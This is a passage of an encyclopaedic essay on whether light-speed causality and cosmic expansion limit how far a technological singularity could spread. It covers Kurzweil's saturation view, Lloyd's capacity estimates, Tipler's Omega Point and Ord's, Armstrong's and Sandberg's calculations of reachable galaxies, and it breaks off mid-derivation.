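# Whether causality limits how far a technological singularity could spread through matter

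## The claim and the physics it rests on

A technological singularity is a hypothetical turning point after which technology improves so fast that people can no longer predict or control where it leads. The usual mechanism is machines that design better machines. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, recalling a conversation with John von Neumann, wrote of progress approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. The statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" of self-improving machines in 1965, and the novelist Vernor Vinge popularised the word "singularity" from 1983 on. The inventor Ray Kurzweil later brought the idea to a much wider public. In the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he describes a period of change so rapid and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he keeps to his date of about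 2045 and adds that the word is a metaphor. Mathematicians use it for a point where a function is undefined, and physicists use it for the centre of a black hole. Kurzweil does not expect any rate of change to become infinite.

A singularity in this sense concerns the pace of progress, and it could happen without affecting any matter beyond the Earth. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that it was already happening. The claim that a singularity would spread through matter is separate and much larger.

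The saturation view is that intelligence will eventually turn all, or nearly all, of the matter in the universe into a computer. Kurzweil (2002) stated it about as plainly as anyone has in *The Intelligent Universe*, a talk for the website Edge. He argued that computing can grow inwards, by using finer structure in matter, or outwards, by using more matter. Inward growth becomes harder somewhere below the scale of atoms, so an intelligence that still wants to grow must then take in new matter. It would start with the Earth and the solar system, which he expects to be nearly full in the 22nd century, and then move on to everything else. His 2024 book calls this process the "Sixth Epoch", in which intelligence spreads through the universe and turns ordinary matter into computronium, or computing matter. Norman Margolus and Tommaso Toffoli of MIT introduced the word "computronium" in 1991 for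 a programmable material. Futurists now use it for matter arranged to compute as much as physics allows, or in Kurzweil's phrase "matter organized at the ultimate density of computation".

### Reach, unity and capacity

The saturation view tends to conflate a universe full of computers with a universe that is one computer. Three questions need separate answers: how much matter a spreading intelligence can convert (reach), whether the converted matter can act as one machine (unity), and how much it can compute (capacity).

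A limit on reach, capacity or unity can leave the other two unaffected. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) considers probes that leave for distant galaxies at the speed of light. The expansion of space sets a furthest distance that they can ever reach, and a probe that passes half that distance can never return or send a signal home. If such a probe turns a galaxy into computing matter, the new machine can compute as much as any other of its mass and design. Reach and capacity are unaffected, but unity is lost because the machine's results can never reach home. A sphere of half the radius has one-eighth of the volume, so seven-eighths of the space that the probes could reach is too far away for them to send anything back.

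Increasing capacity can make unity harder to maintain. In a study of "Jupiter brains" (planet-sized computers), Anders Sandberg lists the density of the parts, their speed and the delay between them as separate limits, and notes that the faster the parts run, the longer the delays seem from inside. Light takes 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon, which would feel like fifteen days to a mind that thinks a million times faster than a human. In 2002, Kurzweil left open whether the intelligent universe would hold many beings or one.

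### Why no influence outruns light

In physics, an event is a point in space at a moment in time. Light leaving an event spreads out in a sphere with a radius of one light-year after one year and two light-years after two. On a graph with time running upwards, the growing sphere traces a cone, called the event's future light cone, which contains everything the event could influence. The past light cone, traced by incoming light, contains everything that could have influenced the event. If two events lie outside each other's cones, neither can affect the other. A machine that starts up today therefore cannot affect anything more than a hundred light-years away by 2126, however intelligent it becomes.

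The name "speed of light" is misleading, because this bound applies just as much to radio, gravity and a physical push as it does to light or rockets. The principle of locality underlies this. An object responds directly only to its immediate surroundings, so a cause here can have an effect elsewhere only if something crosses the space between. If you pushed one end of a steel rod that stretched to Alpha Centauri, the far end would stay still for roughly a quarter of a million years, because the push would pass from atom to atom at the speed of sound in steel. Likewise, a machine on Earth can't convert a distant galaxy without sending something all the way there.

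Why should light speed, $c$, be the ceiling for everything? The argument turns on the order of cause and effect. Take a signal that travels at speed $u$ for a time $t$. According to special relativity, an observer moving at speed $v$ in the same direction measures the time between sending and arrival as

$$t' = \frac{t\,(1 - uv/c^2)}{\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}}.$$

If $u$ is no greater than $c$, this is positive for every possible observer, so all of them agree that the sending came first. If $u$ is greater than $c$, it is negative for an observer moving faster than $c^2/u$, a speed still below that of light. *Wavefunctions and Minkowski Space-Time* (2020) states that for any faster-than-light signal, the effect precedes its cause for some observers.

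According to *A note on a new paradox in superluminal signalling* (2017), one-way faster-than-light signals produce no contradiction. A reply can produce one. Suppose a ship leaves the Earth at 0.6$c$, and both have transmitters whose signals travel at 4$c$ relative to the sender. The Earth sends a question one year after the departure, and the ship answers at once. Under relativity, the answer reaches the Earth 0.886 years after the departure, about six weeks before the question is sent. The answer could then prevent the question from being sent, a contradiction physicists call the Tolman paradox.

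The argument has a gap. Liberati, Sonego and Visser (2001) point out in *Faster-than-c signals, special relativity, and causality* that relativity requires an invariant speed, one that all observers measure alike, but does not by itself make that speed a maximum. Whether faster signals would create causal loops depends on how they propagate, so anyone who proposes such signals has to explain why nobody could chain two of them into a paradox. Quantum mechanics helps less than people often hope. Relativistic causality forbids objects and signals from outrunning light, but according to *The EPR paradox, Bell's inequality, and the question of locality* (2009), it allows faster effects that carry no information, such as the collapse of a quantum state. Kurzweil also conceded in his talk that such effects transmit randomness, which is useless for spreading intelligence.

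### Distance when space expands

Because space is expanding, a machine that can't exceed light speed can never reach some galaxies. If space were static, that limit would only delay its arrival at any given galaxy.

Cosmologists describe the expansion of the universe with the scale factor, $a(t)$, which is the size of cosmic distances at time $t$ relative to today. It was close to 0 at the Big Bang, is 1 now, and will be 2 when the distances between far-apart galaxies have doubled. Dividing the distance between two such galaxies at time $t$ by $a(t)$ gives their comoving distance, which stays roughly constant as the universe expands.

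Gravity holds some collections of galaxies together, so they stay the same size while the expansion of the universe widens the gaps between them. Ord compares them to weights on a stretching rubber sheet, joined by a strong spring. The Milky Way and 54 other galaxies form one such collection, the Local Group. The largest collections, the great clusters, are about 10 million light-years in radius. Matter inside the Local Group will stay within reach for as long as it lasts, but everything outside the group is moving away.

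How far can a signal get, then, if it leaves now and travels for ever? In a short time $dt$ light covers a distance $c\,dt$, which on the comoving map is worth only $c\,dt/a(t)$, and the worth shrinks as $a$ grows. The total is the sum of all these steps from now, $t_0$, to the infinite future:

$$r = \int_{t_0}^{\infty} \frac{c\,dt}{a(t)}.$$

*Cosmological horizons* (Re Fiorentin and Re Fiorentin, 2025) derives this expression for the cosmological event horizon. If the sum is finite, a signal sent now will never get beyond that comoving distance.

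In standard cosmology (ΛCDM, in which constant dark energy makes the expansion accelerate forever), the total comoving distance that light can cover from now on is finite. Ord says that lengths will eventually double every 12 billion years. If this steady doubling began today, light would cover 8.7 billion light-years of comoving distance in the first 12 billion years, 4.3 billion in the next 12 billion, 2.2 billion in the 12 billion after that, and so on, with the total approaching but never exceeding 17.3 billion. Ord's full calculation gives 16.5 billion light-years, slightly less because the proportional rate of expansion is higher now than it will be later. He calls everything within that distance the affectable universe. The halfway limit on his probes follows from the same sum, because a traveller at light speed can cover only a fixed total comoving distance, and each light-year travelled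 outward leaves one fewer for the return.

The horizon depends on continued acceleration. If the expansion never sped up again, $a$ would grow no faster than in proportion to time, the integral would grow without bound, and light would eventually reach any galaxy. Davis (2026) says in the encyclopaedia chapter *The Expanding Universe* that the expansion must become at least exponential, but this is stricter than the integral requires. If $a$ grew only as the square of the universe's age, which is much slower than exponential growth, the horizon would still exist, at 13.8 billion light-years.

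Distant galaxies can recede faster than light without breaking the light-speed limit on signals. The speed at which expansion carries a galaxy away is proportional to its distance, and beyond 14.4 billion light-years that speed is greater than $c$. A galaxy 20 billion light-years away is receding at about 1.4 times the speed of light. *Expanding Confusion* (Davis and Lineweaver, 2003) includes an appendix of textbooks and articles that get this wrong. Davis and Lineweaver explain that the space between us and the galaxy is growing, but the galaxy is not moving fast through its own surroundings, and no observer ever overtakes a beam of light. Nobody could use the recession to send a message, because they would have to change how the distant galaxy recedes, and that change could cross the intervening space no faster than light.

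A galaxy can therefore recede faster than light and still be reachable. A galaxy 15 billion light-years away recedes about 4 per cent faster than light, but it lies inside the horizon, so a signal sent today will reach it. On the comoving map the galaxy stands still and the light always gets closer to it, though more and more slowly.

### Four positions

People who have considered how far machine intelligence could spread disagree about which limit matters most. On Kurzweil's saturation view, sufficiently advanced intelligence will find a way to convert the whole universe, getting around the speed of light if that turns out to be possible. Others hold that causality is the deciding limit, because the horizon restricts how far intelligence can reach and signal delay makes it harder to stay unified. The *h+ Magazine* article *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space* asks how much delay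 a society can tolerate before it breaks into smaller ones. A more technical view is that energy, heat, gravity or some other physical limit will stop the spread before light speed does. Borsten and Kim (2026) give this view some support in *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity*, arguing that those two theories restrict attempts to speed up computation with curved spacetime or exotic fields. The last position is that intelligence doesn't need to stay unified to spread. In a comment on the LessWrong essay *subjective relativity time dilation and divergence*, one reader objects that delay would not hold back an AI that simply values expansion.

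## The case for a universe-wide computer: Kurzweil and Tipler

Ray Kurzweil and Frank Tipler, a mathematical physicist at Tulane University, give the most detailed accounts of how a universe-wide computer could come about. Both treat the speed of light as the main obstacle. Kurzweil thinks an advanced intelligence will probably find a way around it. Tipler thinks nothing will ever travel faster than light, but argues that in the right kind of universe, a universe-wide computer wouldn't require it.

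### Kurzweil's forecast

Kurzweil based the forecast on the growth of computing capacity, which he said in his 2002 talk was multiplying by at least a thousand every decade. He called this estimate conservative because the rate itself was rising. A thousandfold increase per decade is about the same as doubling every year, since ten doublings multiply capacity by 1,024.

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil forecasts that computing will fill the solar system early in the 22nd century. He estimates that a kilogram of matter might do at most 10^50 calculations per second. The solar system has a mass of about 2 × 10^30 kilograms, nearly all of it in the Sun, so its ceiling is about 10^80 calculations per second. He doesn't think anyone would need all of that. One-twentieth of 1 per cent of the matter, running a cooler and more practical design, would give 10^69 calculations per second. His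 growth curves reach that rate around 2100, which is the basis for the forecast.

Kurzweil then extends the same growth to the rest of the universe. Capacity that grows a thousandfold each decade would multiply by 10^90 in 300 years. Seth Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe* (2002), calculates that all the matter in the universe could register about 10^90 bits. Kurzweil concludes from these two numbers that intelligence could saturate the whole universe within 300 years.

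The comparison is loose, because one number is a growth factor and the other is an amount of memory, but the looseness favours Kurzweil. Lloyd's deliberately high estimate for all the computers in the world in 2001 was 10^21 bits. Reaching 10^90 from there takes a factor of 10^69, or 23 decades of growth.

The main difficulty is supplying enough matter. Once designs stop improving, exponential growth in computing requires exponentially more matter, but the volume reachable at light speed grows only as the cube of time. Suppose a solar system whose matter is already fully used for computing sends out probes at the speed of light. After a century, they will have reached roughly ten thousand stars, which raises capacity about ten-thousandfold if each star's matter supports as much computing as the Sun's. Growth at Kurzweil's rate would require a factor of 10^30 over the same century.

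Kurzweil makes his 300-year date for saturating the universe conditional on beating the speed of light. In the 2002 talk he called this "a conjecture at this time" and hoped that intelligent machines would find shortcuts such as wormholes, which are hypothetical tunnels between distant parts of space. In the 2005 book he says he would bet on someone getting round the limit within a couple of hundred years, though he calls this speculation. If that happens, his faster growth curve has intelligence filling the universe before the end of the 22nd century. If the speed of light is a fixed barrier and there are no shortcuts, he writes, saturation will take "billions of years, not hundreds", and intelligence will stay inside our light cone. He concedes that the exponential growth of computing will "hit a wall" in the 22nd century in either case.

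Kurzweil's view seems to have changed little since. According to Daniel S. Smith's review of *The Singularity is Nearer*, he now expects intelligence to fill the universe by 2200, again provided that the speed of light does not limit us.

Kurzweil offers two forecasts. Only the fast one has computation spreading to all matter, and that claim depends entirely on the conjecture. In the slow one, swarms of self-replicating machines, each a few microns across, travel at close to light speed and build copies of themselves wherever they land. Their software could follow as a beam of light. Nothing in known physics forbids this, but in standard cosmology such a swarm could never get beyond the affectable universe, however long it travelled.

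An argument that Kurzweil himself makes provides some evidence against the conjecture. He reasons that a civilisation needs only a few centuries to go from mechanical calculators to filling its region of space with intelligence. Any civilisation that started millions of years before ours should have done this long ago, yet astronomers see no sign of one. Kurzweil concludes that we are probably first. If light speed is a firm limit, we need only be first in our own neighbourhood, because the effects of more distant civilisations may not have arrived yet. If a civilisation can exceed the speed of light within a few centuries of inventing computers, distance no longer explains why we see no others, and we would have to be the first in the whole universe. Kurzweil accepts that this is very unlikely on its face, but he answers that somebody has to be first, and that only those who are first would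 be around to wonder about it.

Kurzweil says much less about unity. In a dialogue with Bill Gates in the 2005 book, he says that once intelligence has saturated the universe's matter and energy, the universe will "wake up" and be conscious, which suggests a single mind. He also says that machines can merge and stay individuals at the same time. He doesn't explain how parts of a mind that are billions of light-years apart would merge. Shortcuts, if they exist, might solve this problem as well as that of reach, but it remains open under the slow forecast.

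### What Lloyd counted

Lloyd's calculation is narrower than a measurement of the size of a possible universal computer, though Kurzweil's use of the 10^90 figure can give the impression that physicists have made such a measurement.

He starts from two limits, one on speed and one on memory. A system whose average energy is $E$ above its lowest possible level can perform at most $2E/\pi\hbar$ elementary operations per second, where $\hbar$ is the reduced Planck constant. The number of bits the system can hold depends on how many distinct states it can be in, which its entropy measures.

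To apply the speed limit to the universe, Lloyd needs the universe's energy. He takes the density of matter $\rho$, converts it to energy by multiplying by $c^2$, and multiplies again by a volume of roughly $(ct)^3$, where $t$ is the age of the universe. Dividing by $\hbar$ gives operations per second, and one more factor of $t$ gives the total since the Big Bang:

$$\text{operations} \approx \frac{\rho c^5 t^4}{\hbar} \approx 10^{120}.$$

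To estimate the memory, Lloyd imagines turning all the matter into radiation, its most disordered state, and counts the bits needed to describe it, which gives 10^90. If gravity can store information too, the number rises to about 10^120, though Lloyd warns that a proper answer requires a quantum theory of gravity.

The volume in the formula extends to the particle horizon, the boundary of the region from which light has had time to reach us since the Big Bang. Every galaxy inside it could have sent us a signal, but they could not all have sent signals to one another. Light from two galaxies near opposite edges has only just reached us in the middle, so neither galaxy has yet influenced the other. Lloyd adds up what all this matter could have computed separately, and does not claim that it could have worked together as one machine. He notes that inflation, a burst of very fast expansion in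 the first moments of the universe, split space into regions that "cannot participate in a joint computation".

Lloyd presents his totals first as upper limits, which a computer made from all the matter in the universe at the beginning of time could not have exceeded. They are also the minimum a quantum computer would need to simulate the universe. His third reading, which he calls more controversial, is that the universe itself is computing. He writes that it is certainly not a digital computer running Linux or Windows, "or at any rate ...", and on this reading most of what it computes is its own motion.

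Lloyd's work therefore supports a claim about capacity but doesn't affect the claims about reach and unity. His numbers also differ from those in Kurzweil's book, which gives 10^90 for both the universe's speed in calculations per second and its memory in bits. Dividing Lloyd's 10^120 operations by the age of the universe gives a speed of about 10^102 per second, a trillion times higher. If computing power grows a thousandfold each decade, it makes up that difference in forty years, so the higher figure hardly affects Kurzweil's date.

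### Tipler's alternative to beating light

Tipler and Kurzweil (2006), in *The Physics of Immortality, Threats to Terran Society, & Self-Replicating Nanotechnology*, debated the problem after a lecture that Tipler gave in July 2005. Kurzweil said that the spread might take a few centuries if the speed of light did not limit it, and billions of years if it did. He suggested wormholes and possible changes in the speed of light as ways around the limit. Tipler replied that these ideas contradict the known laws of physics. Kurzweil objected that recent papers on wormholes suggested otherwise, and neither persuaded the other.

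Tipler himself proposed to "transcend" the light barrier within relativity. As Tipler and Kurzweil record, he claimed that whoever could control the rate at which a universe collapses could send signals back and forth across it infinitely many times in a finite period, with every signal moving at light speed. He added that this works only while a universe is collapsing, so the barrier still holds during expansion.

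Tipler told Horgan (2024), in *Is the Omega Point Ironic Science?*, that the idea was inspired by a 1979 paper by the physicist Freeman Dyson on how life might survive for ever in a universe that never stops expanding. Tipler wondered whether life could also survive for ever in a universe that ends. He gave his fullest answer in a 1994 book, *The Physics of Immortality*. He calls the end state the Omega Point, a name he took from the Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin. He also claims that computers near the end would resurrect everyone who has ever lived. That claim made the book famous, but the argument about signals does not depend on it.

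### Why an ordinary collapse is not enough

Tipler's universe is closed, meaning that space curves round on itself like the surface of a ball, but with one more dimension. It has a finite volume and no edge, and a traveller who keeps going straight eventually returns to the starting point. If such a universe contains only matter, gravity stops its expansion and makes it collapse in a "big crunch".

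How far can light get before the crunch? Let $R$ be the universe's radius of curvature. The sum is the one that gives the cosmic event horizon, with $R$ in place of the scale factor, and the result is now the angle that light covers on its way round:

$$\theta = \int \frac{c\,dt}{R(t)}.$$

For a closed universe that contains only matter, general relativity gives

$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}R_{\max}(1 - \cos\theta),$$

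where $\theta$ is the angle that light has covered since the Big Bang. The radius is zero at $\theta = 0$, the bang, and again at $\theta = 2\pi$, the crunch. Since $2\pi$ is a full circle, light that sets out at the bang goes round exactly once and gets back at the moment everything ends.

This is far too slow for a universe-wide machine. A signal sent when the universe is at its largest can travel only half a circle before the universe ends, so it reaches the opposite side just at that moment. A signal sent any later never gets there. Event horizons therefore divide the machine throughout the collapse, and no part can send a message to all the others. If radiation dominates instead of matter, light covers only half a circle in the universe's entire history.

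Spreading through the whole universe is easier. A civilisation that starts early and expands at nearly light speed reaches the far side shortly after the universe begins to shrink, which is when Tipler expects life to have filled it.

For signals to keep crossing until the end, the sum has to be infinite. If $R$ shrinks in proportion to $\tau^n$, where $\tau$ is the time left before the crunch, the sum is finite when $n$ is less than 1 and infinite when $n$ is 1 or more. Matter gives $n = 2/3$ and radiation gives $n = 1/2$, so the sum is finite in both cases.

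One remedy is to fill the universe with a substance that has negative pressure. *Quantum Cosmology Without Singularities* (2025) gives the exponent for an even collapse as $n = 2/(3(1+w))$, where $w$ is the ratio of a substance's pressure to its energy density, so $n = 1$ requires $w = -1/3$. *Closed Universes With Black Holes But No Event Horizons*, by Tipler, Graber and colleagues, joins an ordinary matter-filled universe to an ending without horizons and shows that a suitable energy field could produce such an ending. However, the field would have to dominate. As a universe shrinks, the density of a substance with $w = -1/3$ rises as $1/R^2$ and that of radiation as $1/R^4$, so ordinary radiation would overtake the field unless something removed the radiation.

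### Steering the collapse

Tipler's main remedy is to make the collapse uneven. In a simple example, the universe shrinks in one direction only, and the distance round it in that direction is always proportional to the time left. If one second remains and the universe is one light-second round, a signal completes its first circuit with 0.37 seconds to go. By then the universe is only 0.37 light-seconds round, so the second circuit is quicker and ends with 0.14 seconds to go, and the third ends with 0.05. Every circuit uses up the same fraction of the remaining time, so the signal can complete infinitely many circuits within the one second.

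This helps only along the shrinking direction. Along the other two, the distance stays much the same while time runs out. The direction of collapse therefore has to keep changing until the end. Physicists call this Mixmaster oscillation, and Tipler writes in *Genesis* that it is required to eliminate event horizons.

A closed universe left to itself would be very unlikely to change direction in the right way. In *The Ultimate Future of the Universe, Black Hole Event Horizon Topologies, Holography*, Tipler cites a result that closed universes without event horizons have "measure zero", which means that a universe with randomly chosen starting conditions has zero probability of being one. Life would therefore have to steer the collapse. He thinks this is possible because the collapse is chaotic, so small pushes have large effects. The steering would take infinitely many separate interventions,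 and life would have to process an infinite amount of information to work them out.

In Tipler's terms, a universe without event horizons ends in a single point. The point lies on a boundary that he attaches to space-time, using a method he credits to Roger Penrose. Two observers have the same endpoint on this boundary if exactly the same events could have influenced them by the end. An ordinary crunch also shrinks the universe to nothing, but observers in different places have different pasts and therefore different endpoints, which together form a three-dimensional sphere. If signals can always get across, everything that happens eventually affects everyone, so all observers share one past and one endpoint, the Omega Point.

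If this proposal worked, it would be the most complete version of the saturation view yet offered. Life would reach all matter, and the resulting machine would have infinite capacity, with its parts in contact until the end. The time left would be finite by the clock, but Tipler (2007), in *Intelligent Life in Cosmology*, suggests measuring time by the number of experiences life still has ahead of it, which would be infinite.

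### Does physics require an Omega Point?

In *The Physics of Immortality* Tipler presented all this as a possibility. The philosopher Graham Oppy points out in *Colonising the Galaxies* that Tipler opens the book by promising readers eternal life on the authority of physics, but says much later that he does not himself believe in the Omega Point. Tipler wrote then that the only evidence for it was its theoretical beauty. He has since told Horgan that he can now prove the theory from the known laws of physics, and he gives the mathematics in a 2005 paper for *Reports on Progress in Physics*.

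Tipler's proof begins with black holes. Stephen Hawking showed that they slowly evaporate, and argued that the information inside them is then lost. Unitarity, a rule of quantum mechanics, forbids such a loss. In a universe that lasted forever, every black hole would evaporate completely and break this rule. Tipler therefore argues that the universe must end before that can happen.

Few physicists would now accept this step, because it depends on Hawking's claim that black hole evaporation destroys information. Hawking withdrew the claim in July 2004, as Kurzweil recounts in his own book. If the information escapes as a black hole evaporates, a universe can last forever without violating the conservation of information, and Tipler has no argument that ours must collapse.

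The second step rests on the Bekenstein bound, a limit on how much information fits into a region of a given size and energy. Tipler argues that if event horizons exist near the final singularity, the bound forces the entropy of the universe towards zero as it shrinks. Because entropy can't fall under the second law of thermodynamics, he concludes that there can be no horizons. This step too depends on a disputed premise. In *Feynman-Weinberg Quantum Gravity and the Extended Standard Model* (2007), the online version of the 2005 paper, Tipler acknowledges that Jacob Bekenstein himself has accepted a later form of the bound by Raphael Bousso, which does not give zero entropy near a singularity with horizons. Tipler thinks Bekenstein's original bound is correct.

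In the last step, Tipler argues that a universe without horizons is infinitely improbable unless somebody steers it, so the laws of physics require intelligent life to survive to the very end to do so. This is an odd inference, because most people would doubt an outcome that needs endless, perfectly judged intervention. It is justified only if the first two steps rule out every other possibility, and they don't.

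### Heat, density and the accelerating universe

Critics have also asked whether anything could compute in the conditions Tipler describes. In a review for *Nature*, the cosmologist George Ellis called the 1994 book "a masterpiece of pseudoscience". His physical objection, quoted in *Colonising the Galaxies*, is that the temperature of a collapsing universe rises without limit. Molecules break up, then atoms, then atomic nuclei, along with anything that could store information reliably. Oppy agrees that it is hard even to imagine life in those conditions.

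Tipler accepts that nothing made of atoms would survive. By "life" he means intelligent computers, and he expects these to run on whatever is available. But he told Horgan that almost all of the computing would happen when the universe is smaller than the Planck length, about 10^−35 metres, and this is the part of his theory most open to objection. Lloyd found that the total number of operations is finite in an evenly collapsing universe full of radiation. For an infinite total, the available energy would have to grow at least as fast as $1/\tau$, but the energy of radiation grows only as $1/\sqrt{\tau}$. An uneven collapse might supply more energy. But Lloyd expects quantum gravity to set a maximum density of energy and of information at the Planck scale, which would rule out an infinite total in any kind of collapse. Tipler replies that classical physics still holds at that scale if the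 universe is close to flat. There is no accepted theory of quantum gravity to settle the question.

Oppy raises the further problem that black holes have event horizons of their own, so anything that falls into one seems to be cut off from the rest of the machine. Tipler has a good reply. An event horizon is by definition a boundary from which signals never escape, and in the model universe that Tipler and colleagues constructed, the information inside black holes does eventually get out, so they have no event horizons. They would still look the same to astronomers as they do now.

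The most damaging objection to Tipler's theory is the 1998 finding, by two teams of astronomers, that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. If the universe expands forever, there will be no collapse for life to steer, as the theory requires. Clément Vidal, in *The Beginning and the End* (2013), considers the finding unfortunate for the theory, which he judges remarkable as modern theology but unsound as science.

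Tipler has given two replies. In his paper on the ultimate future of the universe, he argues that the acceleration of the universe's expansion must be temporary, because black holes would otherwise evaporate and violate unitarity. This repeats the first step of his proof, so it is only as strong as that step. In the 2024 interview, he admitted that he had seen in 1994 that his theory needed a period of acceleration, but that his book had wrongly placed it during the contraction. He called this "the worst mistake of my life" and said that it had made most of his predictions wrong. He now holds that particle physics provides a way for life in the far future to control the dark energy behind the acceleration.

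Even if life could switch off dark energy, it would have to do so everywhere, and Tipler grants that nothing can get around the light-speed limit while the universe expands. A civilisation that switched off dark energy wherever it went could never change a region larger than the affectable universe, which has a radius of 16.5 billion light-years. Measurements show that space is very nearly flat, so if the universe is closed, its far side is hundreds of billions of light-years away. Life spreading from a single source could therefore bring about Tipler's collapse only if the acceleration ended by itself.

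## The case that light speed sets the limit: how much matter can be reached

Ord, a philosopher then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, calculated how many galaxies the affectable universe contains and how quickly that number shrinks. Light speed also limits how fast a civilisation can add to the matter it holds. At growth rates of 1 per cent a year or more, this limit takes effect within 300 light-years, long before any horizon matters.

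### Where the edges lie

All of Ord's distances come from the same sum as the event horizon, with different start and end points. It is easiest to evaluate with the scale factor $a$ in place of time:

$$d = \frac{c}{H_0}\int_{a_1}^{a_2} \frac{da}{\sqrt{\Omega_R + \Omega_M a + \Omega_K a^2 + \Omega_\Lambda a^4}}.$$

Here $H_0$ is the present rate of expansion, and $c/H_0$ is 14.4 billion light-years. The $\Omega$ terms stand for today's radiation (0.000098), matter (0.308), curvature (0) and dark energy (0.692). Ord does the calculation in a spreadsheet of about 6,000 rows and says it takes only school mathematics.

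The sum from the Big Bang ($a = 0$) to today ($a = 1$) is 46.4 billion light-years, the distance to the particle horizon, or edge of the observable universe. The sum from today to the infinite future is 16.5 billion light-years, the radius of the affectable universe. Together they make 62.9 billion light-years, the most that light can cover in the whole history of the universe. Each year the first distance grows by about one light-year and the second shrinks by the same amount, so about 25 more galaxies come into view and about 3 become unreachable.

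The affectable radius is 36 per cent of the observable one. Cubing that gives 4.5 per cent of the volume, so Ord says we could ever affect fewer than 5 per cent of the galaxies we can see. Using an estimate of 0.0009 galaxies per cubic million light-years, he calculates that the affectable region contains about 20 billion galaxies and the observable region about 400 billion. Both counts would rise if astronomers have missed many faint galaxies, but the percentage would stay the same.

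Eventually, only the Local Group will be within reach. Ord calculates that in about 150 billion years the universe will have stretched 2,754-fold. The furthest point light could still reach will then be about 17.3 billion light-years away. That corresponds to only 6.3 million light-years today, too short to get from the Local Group to the next group of galaxies. Earlier estimates of the date ranged from 100 to 175 billion years. Other groups will become isolated from their neighbours at around the same time, leaving any civilisation with only the galaxies in its own group.

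### What a late start costs

Losing three galaxies a year gives little reason to hurry, because it is only about one part in 5 billion of the total. By Ord's figures, waiting a million years would lose 0.02 per cent of the reachable galaxies, and 100 million years would lose 2 per cent. The loss becomes large only for delays on the scale of the universe's age, reaching about 20 per cent after a billion years and about 80 per cent after ten billion. If a singularity came in 3045 instead of 2045, the final total would fall by about one part in 5 million.

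Ord concludes that a civilisation should wait a year if doing so would make its spacecraft even one part in 5 billion faster. Speed matters this much because a craft that holds a constant fraction of light speed can travel only that fraction of the distance light can, and the volume within reach grows with the cube of that distance. At a tenth of light speed, spacecraft could reach only a thousandth of the affectable universe, or about 20 million galaxies.

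Holding a constant speed is difficult, though, because the expansion of space reduces the momentum of anything that coasts through it. A craft must either keep thrusting or stop along the way and relaunch. Ord notes that coasting can cut the reachable distance by up to half.

### Could anything make the trip?

A horizon limits how far signals can reach, but converting a galaxy also requires a machine that can get there, stop and start building. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked out what this would take in *Eternity in six hours*, using only technologies they judged compatible with known physics.

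Their payload is a self-replicating machine, or replicator, which they assume has a mass of 30 grams, including its AI and manipulator arms. They justify so small a machine by comparing it to an acorn, which can weigh a gram and is in effect a solar-powered device that builds a very large factory for making more acorns. Their upper bound is 500 tonnes, taken from a replicating probe that Robert Freitas designed in 1980.

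A fixed launcher, such as an electromagnetic gun, would fire the probes from home, so each would need to carry fuel only for stopping. Even so, the fuel outweighs the payload enormously. To stop from speed $v$, the launch mass has to exceed the final mass by a factor of

$$\frac{m_{\text{launch}}}{m_{\text{final}}} = \exp\left(\frac{\operatorname{artanh}(v/c)}{s}\right),$$

where $s$ is the effective speed of the exhaust as a fraction of light speed. Armstrong and Sandberg use 0.04 for nuclear fission, 0.084 for fusion and 0.567 for antimatter. Stopping 30 grams from half of light speed with a fission engine therefore takes a probe of about 31 tonnes, which they round up to 35.

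The energy would come from a Dyson swarm, a cloud of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. They propose to build it by taking Mercury apart. The first collectors would power the mining of material for more, so the work would speed up and use up the whole planet in about 31 years. They assume that the swarm turns a third of the Sun's output into usable power and that the launcher loses half of that power. The table gives their results for each design, with distances converted to light-years.

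| Launch speed | Engine for stopping | Launch mass | Furthest reach (billion light-years) | Galaxies reached | Time to collect the energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | Fission | 35 tonnes | 4.0 | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| 80% of light speed | Fusion | 15 tonnes | 7.6 | 762 million | 6 hours |
| 99% of light speed | Antimatter | 5 kg | 13.3 | 4.13 billion | 2.3 hours |

The six hours in the title refer to the fusion design, which needs the most energy. It sends two probes to each of 762 million galaxies, at 9 × 10^20 joules per probe. Armstrong and Sandberg aim probes directly at every galaxy instead of hopping from one to the next, since a longer flight takes more time but no more fuel. On arrival, each replicator would build its own swarm and launch a second wave to the surrounding stars.

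Going from 50 to 99 per cent of light speed multiplies the number of galaxies by 36, whereas the cube rule would give about 8. The difference arises because the probes coast, and a coasting probe's momentum falls in inverse proportion to the scale factor of the universe. A probe at 99 per cent of light speed has twelve times as much momentum per kilogram as one at 50 per cent, so the universe has to expand twelvefold before the faster probe slows to 50 per cent. Armstrong and Sandberg count only bright galaxies, whose density is less than half the figure Ord uses, so their totals and his are not directly comparable.

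They name rocket efficiency and intergalactic dust as the weakest parts of the design. Efficiency has little effect on the conclusion. Halving it for the fission engine would make each probe about 300 times heavier, but that would only lengthen the energy collection from half an hour to about six days.

Dust is more serious, because the chance of surviving the journey falls exponentially with the amount of dust encountered. At 99 per cent of light speed, Armstrong and Sandberg send 40 probes to each galaxy so that one gets through. With ten times as much dust, their formula would require hundreds of trillions of probes for each of the furthest galaxies. They concede that this much dust would make it hard to leave the Local Group at all. That seems too pessimistic for the slower designs, for which the same formula gives at most about a thousand probes per galaxy. The fusion launch would then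 need about four months of sunlight instead of six hours.

The replicator itself is the largest assumption, since the case for 30 grams rests on an analogy with seeds. With the 500-tonne version, the fusion launch would need the energy from 11,400 years of sunlight, which is a long time for a civilisation but very short compared with a flight of billions of years. The study makes a good case that energy would not stop a civilisation from launching probes at most of the galaxies that light speed allows them to reach, but it can't show that a machine would still work when it arrived.

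### Why exponential growth stops early

The growth Kurzweil projects would eventually require more matter than can be reached, because the volume reachable at light speed grows only as the cube of time. Any steady exponential growth meets the same limit, and a short derivation gives the distance at which this happens.

Suppose that a civilisation holds all the matter within a distance $R$ of its home, and that matter has a uniform density $\rho$. Its stock is then

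$$M = \tfrac{4}{3}\pi\rho R^3.$$

Differentiating this and dividing by $M$ gives the proportional growth rate:

$$\frac{1}{M}\frac{dM}{dt} = \frac{3}{R}\frac{dR}{dt} \le \frac{3c}{R}.$$

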